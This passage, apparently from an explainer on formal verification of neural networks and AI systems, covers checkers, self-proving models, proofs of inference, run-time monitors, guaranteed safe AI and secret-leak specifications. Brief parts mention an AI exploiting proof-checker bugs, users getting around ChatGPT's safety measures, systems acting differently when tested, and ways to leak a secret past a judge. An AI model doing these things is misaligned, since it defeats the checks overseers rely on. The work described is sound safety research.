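Designers can also use fixed-point arithmetic, which is easier to reason about. It stores every number as a whole-number multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256. Adding two such numbers requires no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't change the result unless a total grows too large to store. Multiplication requires rounding, but the error is at most one step. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to make practically sound verification possible, but they did not build such a verifier.

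Many networks already use whole numbers, often of 8 bits, to save memory and power. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that verifying them requires different methods from those in mainstream tools, which assume real numbers. Rounding the weights to whole numbers also produces a new function, so a proof about the original network does not carry over, and the developers have to verify the rounded one. If they succeed, the trusted base no longer includes the order of addition. It still includes the conversion from metres, the meaning of the network file, the solver or its checker, and the chip, whose behaviour Fetzer argued no deduction could guarantee.

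## Checking each output or computation instead of the model

Someone who needs one right answer may not need a proof about the model. If they can check the answer, they need to trust only the checker, not the network file, solver or chip that produced the answer.

People use the word "verified" for three different claims:

- The model has a certain property.
- This output is correct.
- This model computed this output.

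*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) distinguishes the last two by contrasting models that demonstrate the correctness of their outputs with a "proof of inference", which certifies that an output is what a given model returns for a given input.

No claim on the list implies another. Suppose a company sells a model for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both, and the model returns 1 for every pair. The company can prove that the model has a relevant property, that its output always divides both inputs. It can also prove that the model computed the answer 1 for 252 and 198, even though the right answer is 18.

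The answer 1 is correct for the greatest common divisor of 8 and 9, but that doesn't show which model produced it. A model that always returns 7 is correct for 14 and 21, even though it lacks the divisibility property. A proof about a model also doesn't show that a server used that model.

The claims can be combined. If a model provably meets a full specification and it computed this output, the output is correct. If the specification is partial, the output is guaranteed to satisfy only the properties specified.

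### Why checking can be easier than finding

To prove that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, it is enough to supply two more numbers, 4 and −5. The checker confirms that 18 divides both inputs and that

$$4 \times 252 - 5 \times 198 = 18.$$

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 18 and cannot be larger. Wrong answers have no such proof. The answer 36 fails because it doesn't divide 198, and 9 fails because every integer combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. The proof is valid whether a person, a textbook algorithm or a neural network supplied the numbers.

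Checking the answer here adds trust but saves little time, because a textbook algorithm already finds common divisors quickly. In other cases, checking is much faster than finding the answer. A verifier may search for hours for an input that violates a network's specified property, but a single run of the network confirms the counterexample. Not every answer can be checked quickly. For example, it is easy to test whether a power-grid plan is feasible, but not whether it has the lowest cost.

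### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof made with the AI model Claude, as the German news site KIberblick reports in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

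They had checked four things, following a list that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

1. **The formal statement is right.** It concerns the zeta function, $\zeta$, and requires that whenever $\zeta(s) = 0$, the real part of $s$ is ½, unless $s$ is 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition comes from Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof.
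2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported file.
3. **The code proves that statement and not a similar one.** Two independent tools compared the two.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported file.

The log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that the proof took only minutes to check, although the problem had been open for 167 years. The exported proof takes up 62 gigabytes. One checker needed 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, needed just over three minutes on 64.

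The communities used several checkers because checkers have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that the number of bugs found in Lean's own checker and others spiked in 2026, once AI models had become good at looking for them. Some people feared that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner has not seen an AI try this unless asked. Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, assuming set theory is consistent.

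None of this involved examining Claude. The checkers read a file that would be just as valid if a person had typed it, and the result doesn't show how often Claude's proof attempts fail. A community of experts came to believe the proof within a day because they trusted the checkers and had read the statement, although KIberblick noted two days after the release that nobody had yet understood the proof. This went against De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's 1979 argument that people cannot come to believe a proof that nobody reads.

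### Proofs of the wrong statement

Writing formal proofs used to be the laborious part. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. But people still have to judge whether a formal statement means what they intended.

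The Xena post gives an example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any proof of it.

A successful proof therefore rules out mistakes that make the statement false, but a mistake could still make it too weak. If someone typed $n < 0$ instead of $n \ge 3$, the statement would be true because no natural number is negative, and a one-line proof would pass.

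Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to the Xena post, 290 theorems came with such code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. The 13% also excludes any statements that look right but contain a subtle error, and as of November nobody had checked the collection systematically.

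Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them in a library written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully, and thought the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is good evidence that the statement is true, but weaker evidence that it correctly expresses the classification theorem.

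### AI-written programs with proofs

The same methods apply to software. In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write Lean-checked proofs for 89 published algorithms that make language models run more efficiently. In one of these, speculative sampling, a small model drafts several words or parts of words, and the large model scores them in a single pass. A rule then accepts or replaces each one, so that any given text is exactly as likely as if the large model had written it alone.

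"Exactly the same probabilities" is a precise requirement, and the agents proved it for eight published methods, including five for which it had been claimed but not proved. The system then changes one assumption behind a method, proves that the new version also meets the requirement, and generates its code. One such version made text generation 1.46 times as fast as normal, compared with 1.37 times for the original method.

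The programs are in Python, though, and the proofs are about Lean definitions that an agent writes from the code, one for each line of logic. A test confirms that no line is missing, but it does not prove that each definition matches its line. Programs written by people can have the same gap. According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, proves security properties of Cedar, its language for access permissions, using a model of Cedar in Lean. Engineers compare this model with the production code by testing.

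The first limitation Sadalski and colleagues list is that Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether that statement captures the real problem. They add that a proof covers only what mathematics can represent. The exactness proof shows that the fast method writes like the large model, including its mistakes. Other algorithms discard parts of a language model's working memory. A proof can show that they save memory, but only a benchmark can measure whether the answers stay good.

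### Models that prove their own answers

A model that writes Lean proofs is a special case of a self-proving model, a term from *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024). A self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to prove to a verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier is a simple program that people write for one particular task, and it may exchange several messages with the model.

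A verifier can use an exchange to establish things it could not work out alone. Suppose a wine taster claims that two wines taste different, and you cannot tell them apart. You secretly pour one of them at random, ask the taster which it is, and repeat this 20 times. If the wines are identical, the taster can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of being right every time.

For a task in which $F^*(x)$ is the correct answer to $x$, the verifier $V$ must meet two conditions:

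- *Completeness:* there is an honest prover that can always convince $V$ of $F^*(x)$, for every $x$.
- *Soundness:* for every $x$ and every wrong answer $y$, no prover, however powerful, can make $V$ accept $y$ with a probability above $s$.

A model $P$ is β-self-proving for inputs drawn from a distribution μ if

$$P_{x \sim \mu,\ y \sim P(x)}\big[\,V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after questioning } P\,\big] \ge \beta.$$

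So β is an average over inputs, as in the statistical guarantees, while soundness holds for each input separately. This is an advantage when the input distribution changes, because $V$ may accept the model's answers less often but is no more likely to accept a wrong one. Soundness also doesn't depend on how well training went. Amit and colleagues proved that one of their training methods works, but only by assuming that a certain measure of success is a concave function of the parameters, which is not generally true of neural networks.

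They tested the idea on computing greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000, using a language model with 6.3 million parameters. In the basic method, the model learns to imitate conversations in which $V$ accepted. It can then generate its own conversations with $V$ and learn from the ones $V$ accepts. Alternatively, the training conversations can include intermediate steps of the calculation.

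| Training | Correct answers | Answers that $V$ accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8% | – |
| Imitation | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Imitation, then practice with $V$ | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitation with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model found answers much more easily than it proved them. After training by imitation alone, it gave a correct answer without an acceptable proof for at least 38.5% of the inputs. The best version lost 1.2 points of accuracy and left 4% of answers unproved.

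A user whose answer is rejected can ask the model to try again, but each attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to be accepted. If $s$ is 1%, a model that is always wrong has up to a 63% chance of convincing $V$ at least once in 100 independent attempts. The verifier can make $s$ much smaller by repeating its test with new random choices.

In theory, many tasks are suitable. Paradise (2026), in *Self-Proving Models*, cites the theorem that an efficient verifier exists for every problem that a program can decide using an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the input. However, the honest prover may need an impractical amount of computing time, and someone has to define $F^*$ and prove that $V$ is sound. Nobody can write $V$ for the cat classifier without a definition of a cat. A person could act as the verifier instead, but people make mistakes, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as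 Interactive Proof* (2026) includes the checker's errors in its guarantee.

### Proofs that a particular model ran

A customer who pays for answers from a large model usually cannot see whether the company ran a cheaper one. A cryptographic proof of inference addresses this. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a version that works layer by layer:

1. The company publishes a commitment to the model's weights. This is a short code calculated from them, and finding other weights with the same code is practically impossible.
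2. It runs the model and commits in the same way to the values that pass from each layer to the next.
3. For each layer, it proves that the outgoing values follow from the incoming ones and the committed weights, without revealing the weights.
4. The customer checks every proof and compares the commitment to the weights with the one announced for that model.

The proofs are fast to check but slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. The proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. For a model with 13 billion parameters, *DiFR* (2025) reports 803 seconds for each pass through the network. A language model normally needs one pass for each word or part of a word it writes, so proving an answer of 2,000 such pieces at that rate would take more than 18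 days.

Proving times have since fallen. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) reports 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model processing a text of 512 tokens, including the commitment to the weights. This figure counts only the operations that the proof covers, so it is not directly comparable with the older ones. Increasing the number of parameters 104-fold made proving take 8.3 times as long.

Other methods are much faster but give the customer a weaker guarantee. The scheme in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds, and checking takes about 12 milliseconds. It reveals only the values along one path through the network, and its security relies partly on an assumption about how neural networks behave.

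Even the strongest of these proofs shows only that the committed weights produce the given output from the given input. The company selling the model that always returns 1 can commit to its weights, run it on 252 and 198, and send the customer the wrong answer with a valid proof.

The proof is more useful with other evidence about the same weights. Suppose a hospital has tested a model on labelled scans and found its error rate acceptable. If a remote server later supplies a proof that its answers come from those weights, the hospital knows that the model it tested is the one producing the answers.

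## Guarantees about a system and its environment

A hospital has time to test a model on labelled scans before using it. An emergency braking system acts immediately on each of its network's outputs, and no checker can confirm that a shape in the road is a pedestrian. But the system's designers can start from the rule mentioned earlier, that a moving car stays more than Δ away from everything around it. They can then try to prove this about the car and its surroundings together, and require the network to have only the properties the proof needs.

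### From the car to its network

*Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) recommends this order of work and illustrates it with emergency braking. A camera takes pictures, a deep network detects objects in them, a controller decides whether to brake, and the car's movement changes the next picture.

The next step is to replace the network with a simple stand-in and work out which mistakes could break the rule. Suppose the car approaches a stationary object at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres to stop. If Δ is 2 metres, the car must start braking more than 27 metres away.

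If the object comes into view at 60 metres and the camera takes ten pictures a second, the network gets about 17 pictures before that limit. One detection is enough, provided the controller then brakes fully until the car stops. The network can be wrong about the other pictures, and it doesn't matter whether it calls the object a pedestrian or a lamp post.

The designers can now search for the mistakes that matter. In the braking example, Seshia shows two pictures that the image classifier Inception-v3 got wrong. Only one of the mistakes was a hazard, but a test of the network alone would count both as errors.

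This is a weaker requirement on the network, but a form of the original difficulty remains. "Detect the object before it is 27 metres away" is about pictures, so verifying it means specifying which pictures show an object at which distance. Simulators link pictures to distances by drawing each picture from a description of a scene. Designers can describe a range of scenes, such as streets with a badly parked car, in the programming language Scenic. A companion toolkit, VerifAI, searches those scenes for violations, but failing to find one does not prove that none exist.

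Proofs are possible if a network generates the camera images. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which one network generates an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance and a second network estimates the distance from the image. Each of the benchmark's 21 properties requires the estimate to stay close to the chosen distance. Verifiers consider only five input numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The two best tools proved 8 of the properties and refuted 12. The proofs cover only images that the first network can generate.

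The distance rule also depends on the environment model. If the model lets pedestrians appear anywhere at any moment, one can step out 10 metres ahead, and no car travelling at 20 metres per second can obey the rule. The designers therefore have to restrict the model, for example by assuming that every object is visible from 30 metres away. The proof doesn't apply to streets where this assumption is false.

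### Proving that a loop stays safe

Once the designers have a model of the surroundings, they can try to prove that the whole loop is safe. Consider a drone that must stay within 1 metre of a fixed point on a line. Let $x$ be its position relative to that point. Each second a network $\pi$ moves the drone halfway back, and the wind moves it by an unknown amount $w$ of at most 0.1 metres:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \pi(x_t) + w_t, \qquad \pi(x) = -0.5x, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.1.$$

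One method computes reachable sets, which contain every state the system could be in at a given time. If the drone starts anywhere in $[-1, 1]$, it is in $[-0.6, 0.6]$ after one second and in $[-0.4, 0.4]$ after two. The first step ends inside the starting set, so the drone never leaves that set.

If a verifier computes these sets by bounding $x$, $\pi(x)$ and $w$ separately and adding the results, it gets $[-1.6, 1.6]$ after one second, and the proof fails. Simple bound propagation has the same weakness, but here the slack also accumulates from one second to the next.

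A common remedy is to replace the network with a linear formula plus a margin of error. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of this kind for a network that controls a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A generator network produces the images from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier must prove or disprove that the controller's output stays within a band around a linear formula. If it does, designers can use the formula and the band to analyse the aircraft's movement. Nine tools settled all 60 properties, proving 59 and disproving one.

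Another method avoids step-by-step calculation. It looks for a barrier function $B$ that is at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and that, whenever it is at most 0, is still at most 0 one step later. If such a function exists, the system can never become unsafe. For the drone, $B(x) = |x| - 1$ is a barrier function.

A Lyapunov function $V$ proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a target state $x^*$. It is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else. If $g(x, u)$ is the state that follows $x$ when the controller does $u$, the main condition is

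$$V\big(g(x, \pi(x))\big) < V(x) \quad \text{for every } x \ne x^* \text{ with } V(x) < c.$$

A system that starts in the region where $V$ is below $c$ stays there, because $V$ falls at every step. If the region is bounded and both $V$ and the system's dynamics are continuous, the system also approaches the target.

With $V(x) = |x|$, the value of $V$ at the next step is at most $0.5|x| + 0.1$, which is smaller than $|x|$ only when $|x|$ is above 0.2. The proof therefore shows that the drone returns to within about 20 centimetres of the point, but the wind may keep it from getting closer.

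Finding such a function by hand is impractical for many systems, so people train a neural network to be $V$ and use a verifier to check it. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), calls these functions neural certificates and notes that checking one takes far less work than finding it.

The 2026 competition included 80 properties of this kind for a quadrotor drone that moves in two dimensions. Its state is six numbers, and the networks have only 275 parameters. The designers trained the controller and $V$, and each property covers the states in a random ring $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. The next best tool settled 9, all by counterexample, and no other tool proved any.

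Even those 68 proofs are about a simplified model of a drone. A quadrotor's equations of motion contain sines and cosines, so the designers trained a small ReLU network to approximate the equations and used it as the environment model. To extend a proof to the original equations, which themselves only approximate a real quadrotor, someone would have to bound the network's error and treat it as a disturbance, like the wind above.

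### Monitors and fallback controllers

A learned controller may be too large to verify, or its developers may keep retraining it. Designers can still prove that the system is safe if they add a run-time monitor and a simple fallback controller, an arrangement called the Simplex architecture. The monitor lets the learned controller act only if the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards.

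Suppose the drone's new controller is a huge network that may propose any movement $u$. The fallback is the old rule, $-0.5x$. The monitor accepts $u$ if

$$|x + u| + 0.1 \le 1,$$

and otherwise uses the fallback. At $x = 0.8$, a proposal to move 0.05 metres further out passes, because even with the worst wind the drone ends at 0.95. A proposal to move 0.15 metres further could take it to 1.05, so the fallback takes over and brings the drone to between 0.3 and 0.5. The drone stays within 1 metre whatever the network proposes, and the proof does not mention the network's weights.

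This works only if there is a safe fallback from every state the system is allowed to reach. A car can usually brake to a stop, but an airliner cannot stop in the air. The drone would also be safe if the monitor rejected every proposal, so users need to know how often the monitor accepts the learned controller's proposals.

The monitor also needs an accurate value of $x$. If a perception network measures the car's distance from pedestrians and misses one, the monitor will not intervene to avoid that pedestrian. The method therefore suits learned controllers better than learned perception.

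A second sensor can make detection more reliable. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that if two detectors each fail at most once in $n$ cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in $n^2$ cases. With $n = 1{,}000$, that is one case in a million. But independence is an assumption about the world, and it may be false. Heavy rain, for example, may impair a camera and a laser sensor at the same time.

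Monitors can also test the environment model. If the drone ends up more than 0.1 metres from where its controller sent it, the wind assumption is false and the drone should land. Suppose the drone is at 0.9 metres and the fallback sends it to 0.45. If a gust pushes it 0.3 metres further, to 0.75, it still has time to land safely. If the gust pushes it 0.6 metres, to 1.05, it has already broken the rule by the time the monitor detects the gust.

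### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such guarantees to AI systems in general, including systems more intelligent than people. Their 17 authors include Seshia, Ammann and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
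- a *safety specification*, which describes which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which shows how far the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The world model and the specification correspond to the E and Φ of ordinary verification, but they have to cover much more. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it cannot be exact, it should include too many possibilities rather than too few. The specification should state how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. It could, for example, limit how often accidents of a given size may happen each year.

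Proponents of these guarantees argue mainly that tests cannot give enough confidence that a system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Testers also have to assume that later inputs will resemble the test inputs, and a system that can recognize a test may behave differently during it.

The paper also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade. This history supports using theory, but bridge engineers rely on calculations with safety margins and do not prove that a bridge will stand.

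The definition allows guarantees of very different strengths. The verifier may provide

1. a proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs;
2. a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation;
3. an estimate of such a limit that converges as the computer does more work.

An estimate of the last kind may still be too low whenever someone stops the calculation and uses it.

The world model may be a single model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. A proof that holds for every model in a set is stronger than a proof for one of them. The drone's wind limit defines such a set, and the proof holds for every sequence of gusts up to 0.1 metres. With a distribution, a system may have a low overall risk and still be dangerous if one of the less likely models is true.

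The specification may also be a set or a distribution, and people who are unsure how to write it might learn it partly from data. One example specification in the paper is that an AI system should never act in a way that may plausibly harm a person. Formalizing this requires definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues cite theoretical proposals for both but acknowledge that neither is easy to formalize in general.

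### What the Safeguarded AI programme has done

The British research agency ARIA set out to test these ideas in Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as the programme's first director. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. According to Ammann, the current director, the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

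ARIA has since changed much of the plan. It first cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI systems and moved its £18 million to software tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

In 2026 the agency also dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems, but earlier projects of that kind continue to their scheduled end. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, again gives the pace of AI progress as the reason, since it had disproved the hypothesis that risky AI systems might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

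As of early December 2026, the programme has £59 million and focuses on open-source tools that let large groups of AI agents write formally verified software. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million, and their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a precedent. Ammann reports that its verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

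For physical systems, ARIA highlights a team that studies drug supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified promising uses that it is now developing with companies. ARIA lists no AI system in use that has a quantitative safety guarantee.

ARIA's programme will now test guaranteed safe AI mainly on software, where the environment is easiest to describe, so it will provide much less evidence about models of the physical world. ARIA did not make these changes in response to any failure of world models.

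### Whether anyone can build the world model

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification but objects to what some people promise for it. One of his objections is that even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. This is a good reason not to expect proofs about the weights of such models, but it does not apply to a monitor and fallback, because their proof does not involve the weights. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI also reply that they never intended to verify the weights of large models.

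Another objection is that someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. In Hatfield-Dodds's words, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Ammann largely accepts this description, and expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, so people will have to audit those carefully.

Shifting the guarantee from the network to the system and its environment helps when the new question is easier to answer. For the drone, it replaces a question about a huge network with one about the strongest wind, which people can measure. If a chatbot must not manipulate its users, the new question is about human psychology and is no easier than the original.

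Critics have developed this objection into a broader argument:

1. A proof about a physical outcome needs an accurate model of everything that leads to it.
2. The gravest dangers from AI, such as engineered viruses and mass deception, involve human bodies and minds.
3. Nobody can model bodies and minds accurately, or measure their present state in enough detail.
4. So proofs will not protect people from these dangers any time soon.

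Supporters reject the first premise, because a model can be cautious instead of accurate. The drone's model does not predict the wind or require an exact starting position, yet the proof is still valid. They are right, but a cautious model, even if true, is useful only if the range of possible outcomes stays narrow. If each step doubled the drone's distance from the point instead of halving it, an uncertainty of 1 millimetre would grow to over a metre in ten steps.

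Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that machines should make DNA only with a proof that it is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds responds that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics say that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating years in the life of a whole body, which has some 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

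Supporters answer that the machine could check a narrower property. A virus has to enter a cell to infect it, so a program could compare each protein of the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the DNA if any pair might let the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This avoids simulating a body, but it needs a complete list of surface proteins and a model of their interactions that never misses a dangerous one. It also covers only one kind of harm and would miss, for example, DNA that does damage when someone inserts it into a person's cells with gene-editing tools. Supporters concede that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities, so the objection still stands for DNA.

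The objection also holds for deception, and here supporters largely agree with the critics. Supporters do not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. They recommend it for fields with well-established science, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

Critics argue that this weakens the case for guaranteed safe AI, because its advocates use the dangers of general AI to show that it is important, but narrow applications to show that it is feasible. This criticism of Dalrymple and colleagues is fair, since they present their approach as a general solution to the AI safety problem. Supporters can still reply that many narrow guarantees would make power grids and other infrastructure harder for any AI to attack.

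Supporters also rely on monitors to detect when a world model is wrong. A real guarantee can still need a monitor, contrary to what some critics say, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks the condition. A more serious problem is that a monitor may detect a false assumption too late, as the drone's 0.6-metre gust illustrates. Similarly, a persuasive lie may do harm before any instrument registers a change.

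People also disagree about how much AI can help. Critics expected it to help with proofs, but thought its help with world models would come too late. AI now writes proofs millions of lines long, but there is much less evidence that it can build reliable world models, and ARIA's supply-chain team began by interviewing people.

Another objection is that a proof about a design does not show that the actual machine matches it. Cryptography can tie a proof to a particular program, but users still have to trust the hardware. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems.

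These objections have less force against ARIA's present work. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write formally verified software, but does not accept it as a substitute for making general AI safe, partly because someone can turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent by writing a short loop that carries them out.

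## What could be proved about a language model

The general AI systems in that debate are mostly language models, and the usual definitions of a verified model fit them badly. A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a response $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore

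$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}).$$

Local robustness requires a model to give the same answer for every input close to a given one, but changing one token can change the meaning of a text. "The patient is now allergic to penicillin" and "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" differ by one token, and a medical assistant should treat them differently. Prompts also have no fixed length, so they don't form a box with a set number of dimensions. Because the output is drawn at random, a requirement on $f(x)$ has to become a requirement on a probability. And people use the same model to translate letters, write programs and discuss their health, so a rule that suits one use may be wrong for another.

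Developers most want a model to be harmless and honest. As Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues acknowledge in *BEAVER* (2025), harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Honesty is no easier to specify, because it depends on how an answer relates to the facts and to what the model has learned about them.

### A list of forbidden strings

One way to avoid defining harm is to list a set $B$ of strings and require that the model never output any of them.

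If a language model samples its output, the claim that it never produces a certain kind of response is usually false. The standard formula for turning a network's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so every string is a possible response to every prompt. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, the specification has to say "with probability at most τ" instead of "never".

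Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, make this precise for models that must keep a secret. They fix a finite set $D$ of prompts and a judge $J$, a program that reads a response and returns 1 if it counts as a leak. The requirement is

$$\forall p \in D:\ \Pr\big[J(\text{response to } p) = 1\big] \le \tau.$$

Suppose the secret is the door code 4071, and $J$ checks for those four digits. The model can still leak the code by writing "four thousand and seventy-one". The designers can extend $J$ to decode number words, translations and common ciphers, but Feng and Stiller note that the definition still excludes any leak that no efficient decoder recognizes. A user might also ask for the code with every digit raised by one. The answer, 5182, reveals the secret, but $J$ doesn't detect the leak because its only input is the response.

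$J$ can also flag a harmless response. If the user types 4071 and asks the model to repeat it, the response discloses nothing new, but $J$ flags it as a leak. For other kinds of harm, the right verdict may depend entirely on the prompt. "Yes" is a dangerous answer to some questions about combining medicines and the correct answer to others, so neither including it in $B$ nor leaving it out is right for every prompt. A judge that also read the prompt could do better, but it would have to interpret the conversation, and nobody has a formula for doing that.

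If $B$ really is what the designers want to exclude, they can block any response in $B$ with a few lines of ordinary code, just as Kumar's clamp enforces the groundwater rule, so they don't need a proof about the model. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that such a filter fails when a developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without it.

Testing is a poor substitute for a proof here. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in models and ran all 4,096 prompts in each secret's set, so they knew which models leaked. In the 30 cases with a leak, a test of 256 randomly chosen prompts would miss every leaking prompt about 41% of the time on average. If only one prompt leaks, such a test misses it 15 times out of 16. Running the prompts in batches instead of one at a time changed the verdict in one of 48 cases, so even an exhaustive check covers only one way of running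 the model.

### Undecidable questions and expensive ones

If prompts can be arbitrarily long, nobody can try them all. Bollig proves a stronger limit for recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers called the state. No program can correctly determine, for every recurrent network, whether there is a string to which the network gives a score of at least ½.

The proof uses a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. Two tables translate letters into binary codes, and the puzzle is to decide whether some word has the same translation in both. If the first table has a → 1 and b → 11, and the second has a → 11 and b → 1, then "ab" becomes 111 in both. No program can solve this puzzle for every pair of tables.

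A network can store a binary string as a fraction $p$, because adding a digit $u$ only requires replacing $p$ with $(p+u)/2$. If every code starts with 1, different strings give different fractions. In effect, Bollig's network stores fractions $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two translations and computes

$$A = \tfrac12(x_1 + 1 - x_2), \qquad A(1-A).$$

The product reaches ¼ only if $A = ½$, which means that the translations match. For the word "a", the fractions are ½ and ¾, so $A$ is ⅜ and the product is 15/64, just below ¼. For "ab", both fractions are ⅞ and the product is exactly ¼. A program that could tell whether any word reaches ¼ would therefore solve Post's problem. (The last layer of the network moves the threshold from ¼ to ½.)

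This construction needs numbers with unlimited digits. If the state consists of $D$ numbers of $k$ bits each, it has at most $2^{kD}$ possible values, and a program can explore them all. A state of three 8-bit numbers, for example, has at most about 16.8 million possible values.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer uses attention instead of updating a state. Attention lets each position in a text take a weighted average of information from other positions. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that read a text and accept or reject it. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind in which each position attends to only one other. The table shows whether a program can decide if a given network accepts at least one text.

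| Network | Restriction | Can a program decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (Bollig) | None | No |
| Transformer (Sälzer and colleagues) | None | No |
| Transformer (Sälzer and colleagues) | Precision grows slowly with the length of the text | No |
| Transformer (Sälzer and colleagues) | Limited length | Yes, but NP-complete or harder |
| Transformer (Sälzer and colleagues) | Fixed number of bits | Yes, but NEXPTIME-hard |
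| Simplified transformer (Bergsträßer and colleagues) | Fixed number of bits | Yes, but EXPSPACE-complete |

The last two entries mean that no program can be fast on every network. This is because, as Bergsträßer and colleagues show, the size of a transformer that counts to $2^{2^N}$ need only grow moderately with $N$, and the shortest text that a network accepts may be about that long. For $N = 6$, the count is about 18 billion billion.

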